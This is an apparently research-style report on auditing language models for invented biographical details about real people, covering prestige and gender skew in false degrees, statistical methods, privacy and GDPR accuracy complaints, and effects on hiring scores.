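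A sample of doctors can show which medical school a model invents, but it is of little use for studying invented occupations, which requires people with a wider range of careers. *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD* (Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) covers 2.29 million people, using Wikidata, a public database of facts, and seven language editions of Wikipedia. It includes gender, occupation, citizenship and an index of notability, but the researcher would have to add universities from Wikidata. About a third of the people have no page in the English Wikipedia, so a sample drawn from that edition alone would miss many people outside the English-speaking world. Laouenan and colleagues found very few errors for the best-documented people and an error rate of around 1% for the least notable.

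Neither source includes anyone like Helen Marsh, the drainage engineer. To study people like her, the researcher would need volunteers who supply their own records, as in the study by Staufer and Morehouse. Participants in that study chose which facts to test, but in a study of prestige everyone should answer the same questions about education and work. Otherwise people sensitive about their degrees could leave them out.

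The sample should include people at several levels of fame, but search result counts measure fame poorly. Zhong and colleagues searched Google for the titles and authors of scientific papers. "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White had no citations but 49.3 million results, because the words in its short title matched many unrelated pages. A common personal name would cause the same problem. Zhong and colleagues also searched two large open collections of training text for each paper's title together with its first author. A researcher could search the same collections for a person's name together with an employer.

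Elite graduates and people from small ethnic groups may be rare in the sample, so the researcher might deliberately include more of them. The researcher would then need to weight the results to match the real population, because an unweighted average would reflect the sampling choices rather than the people a model is usually asked about.

### Asking the questions

Each prompt should contain what a real user would know, such as the person's name, job and town. Some prompts should ask for a short biography and others should ask directly about education, because direct questions probably lead to more guessing. Zhong and colleagues suggest giving models an explicit "unknown" option. Asking each question with and without that option would show how many invented details it prevents.

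The researcher should run every test with and without search, and record the date, model version and settings each time. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that with search, the same prompt can produce different answers as web pages and their ranking change.

Asking a model about each person several times makes the estimate more precise, but with diminishing returns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a model's average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in each answer. Repetition reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Four answers cut it by half, six by five-ninths, and unlimited repetition could cut it by only two-thirds. In a study of people,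 each person takes the place of a question, so beyond about six answers per person, it is usually better to add more people.

Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the randomness, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour. In one of his examples, it triples the variance between questions. It can also enlarge a skew. The study should use the same temperature that the product's users get.

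Two control prompts help show where a guess comes from. The method that Staufer and Morehouse adapted compares a model's answers about a named person with its answers about "this person" and about someone with a similar but invented name, such as "Herry Patter" for Harry Potter. For Marsh, the controls would be an unnamed council engineer and an engineer with a made-up name like hers. If the model gives all three a Stanford degree, the default probably comes from the job, but if it gives one only to the two named engineers, the default probably comes from the kind of name.

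Staufer and Morehouse's tool would need to ask open questions to measure this skew. It currently gives the model sentences whose last word is cut to two letters and asks for the complete word. Some of the fragments come from the true answer, and the others are random. Marsh's true university would supply "Br", which points towards Bradford. The random fragments never consist of two consonants, so none could suggest Stanford. A model can ignore the fragment, but the format still favours the truth over some of the most likely inventions.

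### Sorting the answers

Suppose a researcher asks about 1,000 people and sorts the answers as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Correct | 250 |
| Abstained | 300 |
| Copied from a faulty source, or confused with a namesake | 50 |
| Invented | 400 |

Deciding which answers are correct requires rules. Staufer and Morehouse's automatic scoring marked "doctorate" as wrong for the American diplomat Susan Rice because her record said "Doctor of Philosophy". It also rejected Paramount, an earlier employer of the actress Ida Lupino, because her record listed Warner Bros. The famous people in their test averaged 1.82 correct values for each attribute, and many ordinary people have also attended two universities or held several jobs.

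A simple rule for education is to compare the most prestigious university the model names with the most prestigious one the person attended. For Marsh, the comparison is between Stanford and Bradford, even though Stanford appears as an additional master's degree. Each person counts once, which avoids the problem of counting mentions in the profiles of tech workers. Added degrees need a separate count, since the rule would miss an invented doctorate from a university the person attended.

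Search can lead models to confuse people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* tested models on 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia, and gave the models passages retrieved from Wikipedia. One biography began with John Hemming, the explorer and historian, then gave him another John Hemming's physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* addresses this problem by grouping all the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finding the real person who fits them best, and checking every claim against that person's page. The Hemming biography scored 100% when each claim was checked separately and 71% by this method. Few doctors have Wikipedia pages, but the Medicare file can be used in a similar way. If a model gives a John Smith in Ohio the medical school of a John Smith in Texas, the file will show that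 a mix-up is possible.

The researcher can look for copied errors by searching for the false claim and, when the model used search, reading the pages it cited. Some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Staufer and colleagues note that researchers cannot tell from the output alone whether a model memorised a fact, inferred it from clues or relied on what is common in the population.

### Scoring prestige

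The simplest scale counts universities on a chosen list as elite and all others as non-elite. The choice of list can greatly affect the result. In the study by Ranjan and Gupta, ChatGPT named Berkeley at 13 times its LinkedIn rate, Stanford at 16 times, Harvard at 29 times and MIT at 32 times. The LinkedIn rates are probably too low, but the comparison between universities is still useful. A list of only Harvard and MIT would give about twice the ratio of a list of only Stanford and Berkeley. Researchers should publish the list before collecting answers and check whether the conclusion holds for other reasonable lists.

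A list also misses smaller changes, such as a move from a little-known university to a well-regarded one just short of elite. A graded scale captures these, but every available scale has weaknesses.

| Scale | What it measures | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | The share of applicants a university admits, or their grades | A university can look more selective by attracting more applications, and admissions systems differ between countries |
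| University rankings | Usually a mix of research, reputation and other measures | They often favour research over teaching, change from year to year and hide differences between departments |
| Occupational prestige scores | How highly people in a survey rate each occupation | One score may cover both junior and senior staff, and ratings differ between countries and periods |

Occupational scales would miss some of the upgrades that people have complained about. A false promotion from engineer to chief engineer might not change the score, and false awards need to be counted separately.

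### Upgrades, downgrades and the random benchmark

Of the 400 people with invented universities, suppose that 40 attended an elite one. The model's answers are as follows.

| | Given an elite university | Given another university | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended an elite university | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Attended another university | 108 | 252 | 360 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

All 400 answers are wrong, including the 12 in the top left, where the model replaced one elite university with another. Three formulas summarise the table:

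over-representation ratio = share given an elite university / share who attended one = 30% / 10% = 3

upward error rate = upgrades / people who did not attend an elite university = 108/360 = 30%

downward error rate = downgrades / people who attended one = 28/40 = 70%

The downward rate is higher. Most universities are not elite, so most wrong guesses about an elite graduate will be downgrades even if the model has no tendency to understate people's education. Measuring the skew therefore requires comparing both rates with those an unbiased guesser would produce.

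A random guesser that ignored the individual and followed the base rate would name an elite university 10% of the time. It would upgrade 36 of the 360 people who did not attend one (10%) and downgrade 36 of the 40 who did (90%). The model made 108 upgrades, three times as many as the random guesser, and 28 downgrades, 8 fewer.

A quick way to test whether chance could explain the imbalance is to divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. If every change of status were equally likely to be up or down, the quotient would usually fall between −2 and 2. Here it is (108 − 28)/√136, or about 6.9, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test assumes that each person contributes one independent result.

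The benchmark of 36 is slightly too low because the table includes only wrong answers, and a random guesser is sometimes right. If there were 100 equally common universities, ten of them elite, the guesser would be right 1% of the time and would need about 404 people to produce 400 wrong answers. Those would include 36.4 upgrades and the same number of downgrades. With only 20 equally common universities, two of them elite, there would be about 38 of each. Upgrades and downgrades remain equal in both cases, so comparing them is more reliable than using either count alone.

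Leaving out the people whose details the model can recall can matter more. Suppose 15% of all 1,000 people attended an elite university. These graduates are more famous, so the model can recall where many of them studied, and only 10% of the 400 people it guesses about attended one. If it guesses at the correct rate for the whole group, 15%, it would make 54 upgrades and 34 downgrades. This is a real prestige skew for the obscure people, but it comes from treating them like the whole population rather than from overestimating how common elite degrees are.

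### Samples that can only show one kind of error

If the researcher had tested only the 360 people who did not attend an elite university, the unbiased guesser would have made 36 upgrades and no downgrades. It would look biased towards prestige because nobody in the sample could be downgraded. The researcher also could not calculate the over-representation ratio, because the true share would be zero. Helen Marsh's false Stanford degree is limited as evidence in the same way, and so is any collection of upgrades reported only by people without elite degrees.

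Including too many elite graduates causes the opposite problem, an excess of downgrades. With 200 elite graduates and 200 others, a guesser that names an elite university 10% of the time would make 20 upgrades and 180 downgrades. A researcher who deliberately included extra elite graduates must therefore weight the results before comparing the two counts.

Graded scales have a similar problem. A random guess can't lower the score of someone from the lowest-ranked university or raise the score of someone from the highest-ranked one. The average change in score is meaningful only if the sample, after weighting, has the same spread of scores as the population.

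### Comparing groups

To measure stereotype skew, the researcher can calculate how far the model raises each group's share of elite degrees and then compare the groups:

difference = (share of women given an elite university − share who attended one) − (the same for men)

Suppose the 400 people are half women and half men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People with invented universities | 200 | 200 |
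| Attended an elite university | 16 (8%) | 24 (12%) |
| Given an elite university | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) |
| Upgrades | 46 | 62 |
| Downgrades | 12 | 16 |
| Increase in the elite share | 17 points | 23 points |
| Over-representation ratio | 3.1 | 2.9 |

The difference is −6 percentage points, so the model raises men's share by more than women's and widens the absolute gap from 4 points to 10. The ratio is slightly higher for women because their true share is smaller, so the relative gap narrows slightly. A researcher who chose between the measures after seeing the results could report a skew either against women or in their favour. The difference in points is a better main measure for most purposes, since it reflects how many people the model affects, but the researcher should report both.

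The sample is also too small to establish a 6-point difference. The standard error is about 5.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −17 to +5. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (by Richard Young and Alice Matthews) reports the smallest difference each of its tests could reliably detect, calculated as 2.8 times the standard error. By that formula, the smallest detectable difference here would be about 15 points. Detecting a 6-point difference would take about 2,600 people with invented universities. If the model invents a university for 40% of people, the researcher would need to start with about 6,500. The same 400 people were more than enough to establish the overall prestige skew, so a researcher could easily find that skew and wrongly conclude that the model treats women and men alike.

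### When a model abstains more for one group

Comparing women and men can be misleading if the model abstains more often for women. Suppose a researcher asks about 100 women and 100 men, none of whom attended an elite university. The model abstains for 50 of the women and none of the men, then names an elite university for 20 women and 25 men. The share given an elite university is 40% for women and 25% for men if abstentions are excluded, but 20% and 25% if they are included.

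The two comparisons give opposite results, but both are useful because the first describes the model's guesses and the second describes what happens to the people a user asks about. If the model abstains mainly for the most obscure women, the women it still guesses about are also better known than the men. Repeating the questions without an option to abstain would show what the model guesses about everyone.

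Young and Matthews show how to test whether missing data is spread unevenly across groups. They asked models to assess imaginary patients who differed in race and sex, and 70 of the 58,080 responses were unusable. They shuffled the "unusable" labels among the patient groups thousands of times and found that the real distribution was no more uneven than chance would produce. With so few unusable responses, the test could have detected only a large imbalance. A study in which models often abstain would have much more data for this test.

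### Repeated answers and unusual names

Ten answers about one person do not carry as much information as one answer about each of ten people. If a model almost always gives Marsh a Stanford degree, the later answers add very little. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers a sample is worth:

effective sample = total answers / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of answers per person, and r is the correlation between answers about the same person. With 40 people, ten answers each and a correlation of 0.6, the 400 answers give about as much information as 62 independent ones. Treating all 400 as independent would make the standard error about 2.5 times too small.

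Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error in a reading test with many questions about each passage. The easiest way to account for several answers about the same person is to average them before any other analysis. Another is to resample whole people, with all the answers about them, when estimating uncertainty, as the free software library *evalci* (2026) does for groups of related questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a third option, a statistical model that gives each group of related questions its own baseline. The model works equally well with a baseline for each name.

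As in the résumé experiments, a single name can distort a comparison between groups. In the pain study, Google's Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate White men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's when only the name indicated the patient's race and gender. Young and Matthews used two names for White men. The other groups' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Young and Matthews might have reported a small bias against White men if they had used only Greg Baker.

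They also measured how often a model's answer changed when they repeated the same prompt. One model, Ministral 3 14B, gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of identical prompts. A name-swap test of universities needs this baseline too. If replacing Helen with Henry changes the university 60% of the time, but asking about Helen twice changes it 58% of the time, the name has little effect.

### What names reveal besides race and gender

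Names signal class as well as race, because parents' education and income influence the names they choose. If a researcher's list of typically Black names includes names more common in poorer families, a model that gives those people less prestigious universities may be responding to either signal. The researcher can reduce this problem by choosing names from several social classes within each racial group. With real people, it also helps to compare people with similar true education, though this cannot remove every difference that a name suggests.

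Name lists should also reflect how people interpret the names. Young and Matthews chose their Hispanic and Asian names themselves, without testing which group people associate with each name. Staufer and colleagues add that the same name can suggest different things in different countries.

Recorded or self-reported gender is better than a guess from the first name. If a program misclassifies 10% of women as men and 10% of men as women, and the groups are equally large, a true gap of 6 points will appear as 4.8 points. The errors may also not be random. A program that mistakes an Italian man called Andrea for a woman may fail on the same kinds of names that mislead the language model. Guesses at ethnicity from surnames have similar problems. Zhong and colleagues used them only to compare overall distributions, never to label individuals.

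Names influence a model's answers partly because the model can infer true facts from them. In Staufer and colleagues' user study, GPT-4o got 50.3% of facts right for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for the others. A model may therefore make fewer errors about one group only because that group's names are more informative. This is another reason to report how often the model invents details about each group, as well as which way those details skew.

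### Many comparisons at once

A study of eight models, three attributes and five pairs of groups, with and without search, would involve 240 comparisons. Even if the models had no skew, about 12 of these would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance.

The Holm method deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/240, the next below 0.05/239 and so on, and the researcher stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported. Either method should cover every comparison the researcher made, including the uninteresting ones.

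Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger experiment. Twenty-five had p-values below 0.05, but none survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across the whole experiment. Six survived a Holm correction within one model and type of question, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered an opioid more often. Borderline results can also change when the same analysis is rerun. In an early version, one corrected p-value moved from 0.064 to 0.044 on the same data because the program had drawn different random numbers.

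The researcher can avoid much of this problem by choosing one or two main comparisons in advance, such as the overall balance of upgrades and downgrades and the difference between women and men. The researcher can use the other comparisons to find questions for a later study.

### Which base rate to use

A known-truth test compares a model's answers with the true records of the same people, which provide a convenient base rate. The appropriate rate still depends on what the prompt reveals. If the prompt says that someone is a software engineer at Google, the right comparison is the share of elite graduates among Google's software engineers. Using the share among all software engineers would make a reasonable inference from the employer look like a prestige skew.

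Studies of fictitious people have to take their base rates from population statistics, which limits what they can examine. *Generating the Modal Worker*, which used American labour statistics, covered only occupations with at least 50,000 workers and left out non-binary people because the statistics had no comparable figures. Statistics on which universities people in each occupation attended are probably harder to find than figures on gender or race, which is a strong reason to use real people with known records.

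### Whether matching the base rate is the right goal

A model that matched the base rate would have no overall prestige skew, but it would still assign people universities they never attended. The table compares four ways of answering for the 400 people, using the simple random benchmark.

| Way of answering | Upgrades | Downgrades | Over-representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 108 | 28 | 3 |
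| Random guess at the base rate | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| Always name a non-elite university | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | Does not apply |

If the model has to guess, it makes the fewest errors of status by always naming a non-elite university, but it then assigns a non-elite degree to everyone who has an elite one. If it instead names elite universities at their base rate, it makes almost twice as many of these errors, but it raises people's status as often as it lowers it. Minimizing errors therefore conflicts with avoiding skew, even without considering gender or race.

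One argument for matching the base rate is that balanced errors cancel out when someone uses many answers together. A researcher who generated profiles of 10,000 engineers would at least get the right share of elite graduates. The base rate is also the natural standard for imaginary people, because they have no real degree to check the answer against.

Even if errors balance out overall, they can still harm individuals. If a model takes away one doctor's Harvard degree, giving another doctor a false one does not help the first. Staufer and colleagues argue that the harm often lies in attaching a claim to a named person, whether or not the claim is accurate. By that standard, all 400 answers are faults, and so is a correct guess that the model presents as knowledge.

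Guesses that match base rates also reproduce existing inequalities. When the true rates differ by gender, a model can't both match them and ignore gender. In the example, 8% of the women and 12% of the men attended an elite university. A model that matched both rates would give women elite degrees less often because of their sex. If it used 10% for everyone, it would treat the two groups alike but overstate the women's rate and understate the men's.

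For real people, the main measure should therefore be how many receive a false detail, with the skew reported alongside it. A study that ranked models by skew alone could get the order wrong. Suppose a newer model abstains much more often and invents universities for only 50 of the 1,000 people, five of whom attended an elite one. It names an elite university for 18 of the 45 who had not attended one and for two of the five who had. Its default is stronger, with a ratio of 4 compared with 3 for the older model, but it does less harm because it upgrades 18 people instead of 108.

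A study should put answers openly worded as guesses in a separate category, because counting them all as faults would be too strict. For example, "She probably studied in Britain, but I have no record of her degree" gives Marsh's colleague a reasonable inference and a warning. The study should also check whether the wording would lead an ordinary reader to treat the guess as a fact.

### Privacy and consent

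An audit of real people creates false statements about them. The doctors in the Medicare file are listed publicly, but they did not agree to have a chatbot invent degrees for them. Publishing their names with the false medical schools could also spread the errors, since search engines might index the table and later models might train on it. The researcher can instead publish totals, code and prompts with the names removed, and could let other researchers apply for access to the full answers to check the work.

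The names still go to the company that runs the model and, when search is on, possibly to a search provider. After the session ended, Staufer and Morehouse's tool did not keep the facts that participants had entered, but the model's provider had received their names and the two-letter fragments, which the participants had explicitly agreed to. Shortening the facts did not make the data anonymous, and Staufer and colleagues warn readers not to mistake the shortening for a privacy measure.

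Asking for consent can change who takes part and what they reveal. In Staufer and colleagues' first survey, 60% of 155 people were interested in a tool for checking what models associate with their name. They were most worried about phone numbers, medical conditions and home addresses. But when other participants used the tool, fewer than 3% tested their phone number or medical conditions. Degrees are less sensitive, but volunteers may still have more information about themselves online than people who refuse. A study could use public records for its main sample and volunteers for people like Marsh, then report the two groups separately.

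Public figures and invented names raise fewer problems, but they still raise some. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) used public figures and invented control names, and checked the control names against Wikidata to exclude notable people. An invented name can still match a private person, because most people have no Wikidata entry. Many women are probably called Helen Marsh, so researchers should not publish even a made-up profile with a realistic combination of name, employer and town.

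European law may also apply to the model itself. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous, according to PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026). Staufer and Morehouse ask whether people's rights to see, correct and erase data about them should extend to what a model generates. Their participants did not regard 87% of the outputs as privacy violations, but 72% of participants wanted to be able to correct or erase what models produced about them. An audit that recruits volunteers should therefore show them their own results and explain how to ask the model's developer for a correction.

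## What follows when invented details are used, and what reduces them

An invented degree does little harm unless it affects a decision, as when an employer, a lender or a grant committee relies on it or asks a model to decide. Several experiments have asked models to judge candidates from supplied records, changing one detail at a time. The results show how much a false detail could change a model's judgment once it is in someone's file.

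### How much a famous university raises a score

*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* describes three experiments in which models scored imaginary candidates from 0 to 10. The four models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. The models judged 30 scenarios covering scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and public policy proposals. Each experiment produced 1,440 scores.

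In the first two experiments, the researchers changed only the candidate's name and university. The table shows the average scores.

| University | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.76 | 7.76 |
| University of Chile | 7.57 | |
| National University of Colombia | 7.58 | |
| National Autonomous University of Mexico | | 7.53 |
| Framingham State University, Massachusetts | | 7.47 |
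| University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | 7.46 | 7.45 |

In the first experiment, candidates from MIT scored 0.297 points higher than otherwise identical candidates from Guayaquil, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.175 to 0.422. This gap is small on a ten-point scale, but the scores were close together. For an MIT candidate called John Smith, the standard deviation was 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on the model, so a gap of 0.3 points could change the order of two similar candidates.

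In the second experiment, the estimated effect on the score was 0.185 points for a university's prestige and 0.126 for its country. But most of the difference was between MIT and the other universities, since in both experiments MIT's lead over the runner-up was larger than the whole spread among the rest. Replacing one ordinary university with another might hardly affect a score, but MIT is one of the universities that models tend to supply by default when they invent details.

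The effect of names was too small to distinguish from zero. Omar Al-Hassan scored 0.094 points higher than John Smith on average, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.204, and Juan Carlos Rodriguez scored 0.073 points higher than Smith. The paper concludes that training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval for Al-Hassan includes differences larger than the 0.185 points attributed to prestige. The experiment also used only one name for each origin, and all three were men's names.

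The third experiment varied the journal the candidate had published in. A paper in *Nature* raised the score by 1.94 points compared with one in a little-known journal that one of the researchers edits. The university made a difference of only 0.34 points. A reviewer has good reason to value a *Nature* paper, so the gap is not necessarily a bias. But it suggests that a false publication, and perhaps a false award, could distort a decision far more than a false degree.

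From these figures, we can also roughly estimate how much a skew in invented degrees could contribute to a score gap between women and men. In the invented example used earlier to explain measurement, a model gave elite degrees to 25% of women and 35% of men. If each elite degree added 0.3 points, men would score 0.03 points higher on average. A woman whose real MIT degree was left out would lose 0.3 points, ten times the average gap.

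These results all concern credentials that the researchers supplied. Howell and colleagues also supplied the author's university in their peer-review audit, and found an even smaller penalty for low prestige. Neither study tested how a model judges a false degree that a model invented.

### Summaries that change with the name

A model can also influence a decision through its choice of words, without inventing a credential. In *Bias in the Tails*, four models wrote roughly 983,000 summaries of made-up résumés, each matched to a real job advertisement. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that explained how the applicant's experience suited the job. The researchers prompted the models to refer to the applicant neutrally, and almost none of the summaries contained the name.

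The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name. The fourth sentence sometimes changed, mostly in the three open models. For one chief executive job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier scored the woman's sentence 0.08 for agency and the man's 0.90, although many readers would see little difference between them.

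GPT-4o mini and Gemma then scored each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. For summaries that Gemma wrote, the table shows how often changing an applicant's name moved their score across a pass mark of 6.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The fourth sentence alone made decisions less stable, but the full summary had no consistent effect. Compared with the résumé, it made GPT-4o mini's decisions slightly more stable and Gemma's slightly less stable. But in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most in agency, the full summaries led to scores at least two points apart for different names 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the original résumés.

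No group consistently gained or lost from the fourth sentence, so a comparison of group averages would have missed the instability. Much of the instability also had little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the fourth sentence unusually much, running the model again with the same name also produced an unusually large change, so an applicant could pass or fail partly by chance.

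When researchers change only the name on an application, models often favour the groups that employers have tended to reject. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used real applications from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, and asked eight models to rate them from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The cause is uncertain, but in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suspect it is post-training meant to correct bias.

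GPT-3.5, one of the eight models, favoured women and minorities in this audit but White applicants and men in the one by Gao and colleagues. The two audits used different jobs and possibly different versions of the model. Gaebler and colleagues also supplied full résumés and interview transcripts, while Gao and colleagues supplied a short profile. The direction of a model's bias in one hiring task is therefore a poor guide to its direction in another.

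A preference for women at the scoring stage also would not cancel a skew at the writing stage. Gaebler and colleagues gave every version of an application a degree from one of three similarly ranked Texas universities, so prestige could not affect the comparison. If one model left a woman's real MIT degree out of a summary, a second model could favour women slightly and still rank her lower. In the nearest test of both stages, GPT-4o mini scored résumés it had written itself, and the women's lower age lowered their scores by less than a tenth of a point out of 100.

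### Harm to the person and to the reader

The evidence of harm is clearest for false accusations. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it generated a false claim that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. Euronews (2025) reported that the answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. A neighbour who recognised those details would have had more reason to believe the rest.

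The case that flattering errors do harm rests mostly on argument. Suppose Helen Marsh's colleague copies the false Stanford degree into a conference programme, and a prospective employer later finds that Stanford has no record of her. The employer will probably suspect Marsh before a chatbot, because people usually supply their own biographies. She may not know that the programme lists the degree. The published accounts of false biographies described earlier include no case like this, so how often it happens is unknown.

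A person could lose work if a model invents a weaker record for them. The experiments support this indirectly, by showing that models give lower scores to less prestigious records, but they do not show that anyone has lost a job this way. Courts have begun to consider harm from automated screening more generally. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. Those claims concern how the software assesses people, not whether it invents facts about them.

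People have less reason to complain about flattering errors, so those errors may go uncorrected for longer than damaging ones. This is an inference, since the shortage of complaints about false degrees could also mean that such errors are rare or that few people care about them.

A false credential can lead readers to make a worse choice, even when nobody lied and the person it describes doesn't mind. A patient might choose a surgeon because of a Harvard degree the surgeon never earned, or a committee might pass over someone with a real one.

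### The duty of accuracy in European law

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is inaccurate for the purpose they use it for. People can also demand corrections to data about them.

noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has filed two complaints about false personal details in ChatGPT. The first, in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. The complainant was an unnamed public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, the campaigner behind noyb. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Schrems that it could not stop ChatGPT from producing the wrong date. The Austrian regulator decided that the case was not for it alone, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission.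 noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, still listed it as pending in late 2025.

The second complaint concerns Holmen. noyb (2025) filed it with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, and by June the Irish commission was leading the case. noyb wants OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model so that it stops producing inaccurate results about people. The complaint was still pending in November 2026, according to noyb's page on the case.

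OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A noyb lawyer, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer. A task force of European regulators similarly found that OpenAI's warnings helped users avoid misreading the output but were not enough to comply with the accuracy principle, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

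Enforcement has been weak. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over its legal basis for using personal data, its transparency, a data breach and the lack of age checks. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), no other European regulator had by then published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. The court had not yet published its reasons, so it was unclear whether it had rejected the findings or only the penalty.

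In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI had failed to meet the accuracy requirements of their laws with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had not assessed the general accuracy of what they said about individuals. British Columbia's rule is narrower and applies when someone uses the output to make a decision about the person it describes or passes it to another organisation. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings and had already retired both models.

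OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its system cards now include assessments of accuracy about individuals, but the hallucination sections of its latest cards contain no separate results for questions about people.

### Whether a flattering falsehood counts

The GDPR's duty of accuracy probably covers a false Stanford degree, because Article 5(1)(d) does not require an error to damage anyone's reputation. Schrems's complaint about a wrong birth date rests on the same principle as Holmen's complaint about a false claim of murder. Defamation law generally protects people only from statements that harm their reputation, so Marsh would have little chance of winning a defamation suit over a flattering error.

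An invented statement about a person may or may not be personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. An invented Stanford degree appears factual in a biography that gives Marsh's real name and job, but might not in an openly fictional story about an engineer called Helen Marsh.

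The purpose of the data could also matter. A company might argue that its model produces a probable continuation of a text rather than a record of someone's education. That argument is harder to accept if the company sells the model as a research assistant. Neither of noyb's complaints has yet produced a published ruling on this point, and neither concerns a flattering error.

### Why balanced guesses are still false

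For real people, the aim should be fewer guesses, because making a model's guesses match the base rate would remove prestige skew but leave most of them false. If Marsh's biography mentioned Leeds instead of Stanford, the error might be harder to spot, because a Leeds degree wouldn't surprise anyone who knew her. The Leeds error would also breach a duty of accuracy as much as the Stanford one, since the duty applies to each person's data and not to the average.

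### Instructions to be fair and hidden names

Telling a model to be fair worked poorly in two experiments. Gaebler and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5, the only model they tested this way, to follow the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination. The model still gave women and minorities higher ratings. In Wan and Chang's reference-letter experiment, a similar instruction greatly increased the differences between racial groups in two of three models. Such instructions also don't supply missing facts, so a model that follows them could still give Marsh a false degree in a biography.

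The one direct test of hiding names, which seems a more promising approach, found little benefit. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the real applications, and the differences between groups in who received high ratings barely changed. This leaves open whether hiding names works, because the real applicants may have differed in experience and the names had only a modest effect to begin with. However, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text, perhaps from past jobs or ways of speaking.

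Employers who use a model to summarize résumés should also remove the names before the model reads them. In *Bias in the Tails*, the summaries given to the judges left out the name but still varied with it, so removing names from the finished summaries is too late. Someone who wants help with a résumé can likewise leave the name out of the prompt and add it to the finished draft. This prevents the model from guessing a nationality from the name, but the model can still invent a degree to suit the job.

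Hiding the university from a judge would remove MIT's advantage by design, though the prestige experiments did not test this. It would also hide genuine degrees, which may be relevant to the decision, and it would leave an invented degree uncorrected in the record it came from.

### Abstaining and searching

Abstention targets the invention itself, and its measured effects are large. On OpenAI's SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and gave about a third as many wrong answers. The two models differ in other ways, so abstention may not explain the whole gap, but Kang and colleagues taught a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions by changing only its training labels or rewards. Neither test measured whether abstention reduces false degrees in biographies.

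A model that abstains too much will sometimes withhold a fact it has learned. Marsh's colleague would lose little if a chatbot omitted her degree, but might stop using one that also omitted her job. A developer therefore has to teach the model to distinguish facts it has learned from details it would invent, not just to write less.

Search reduces errors about well-known people. In OpenAI's biography tests, it cut the share of false claims by about three-quarters for both GPT-5 with reasoning and o3. Links to sources also let readers check claims, but they help only if readers follow them, since a model can cite Marsh's real staff page as the source for a degree that the page does not mention.

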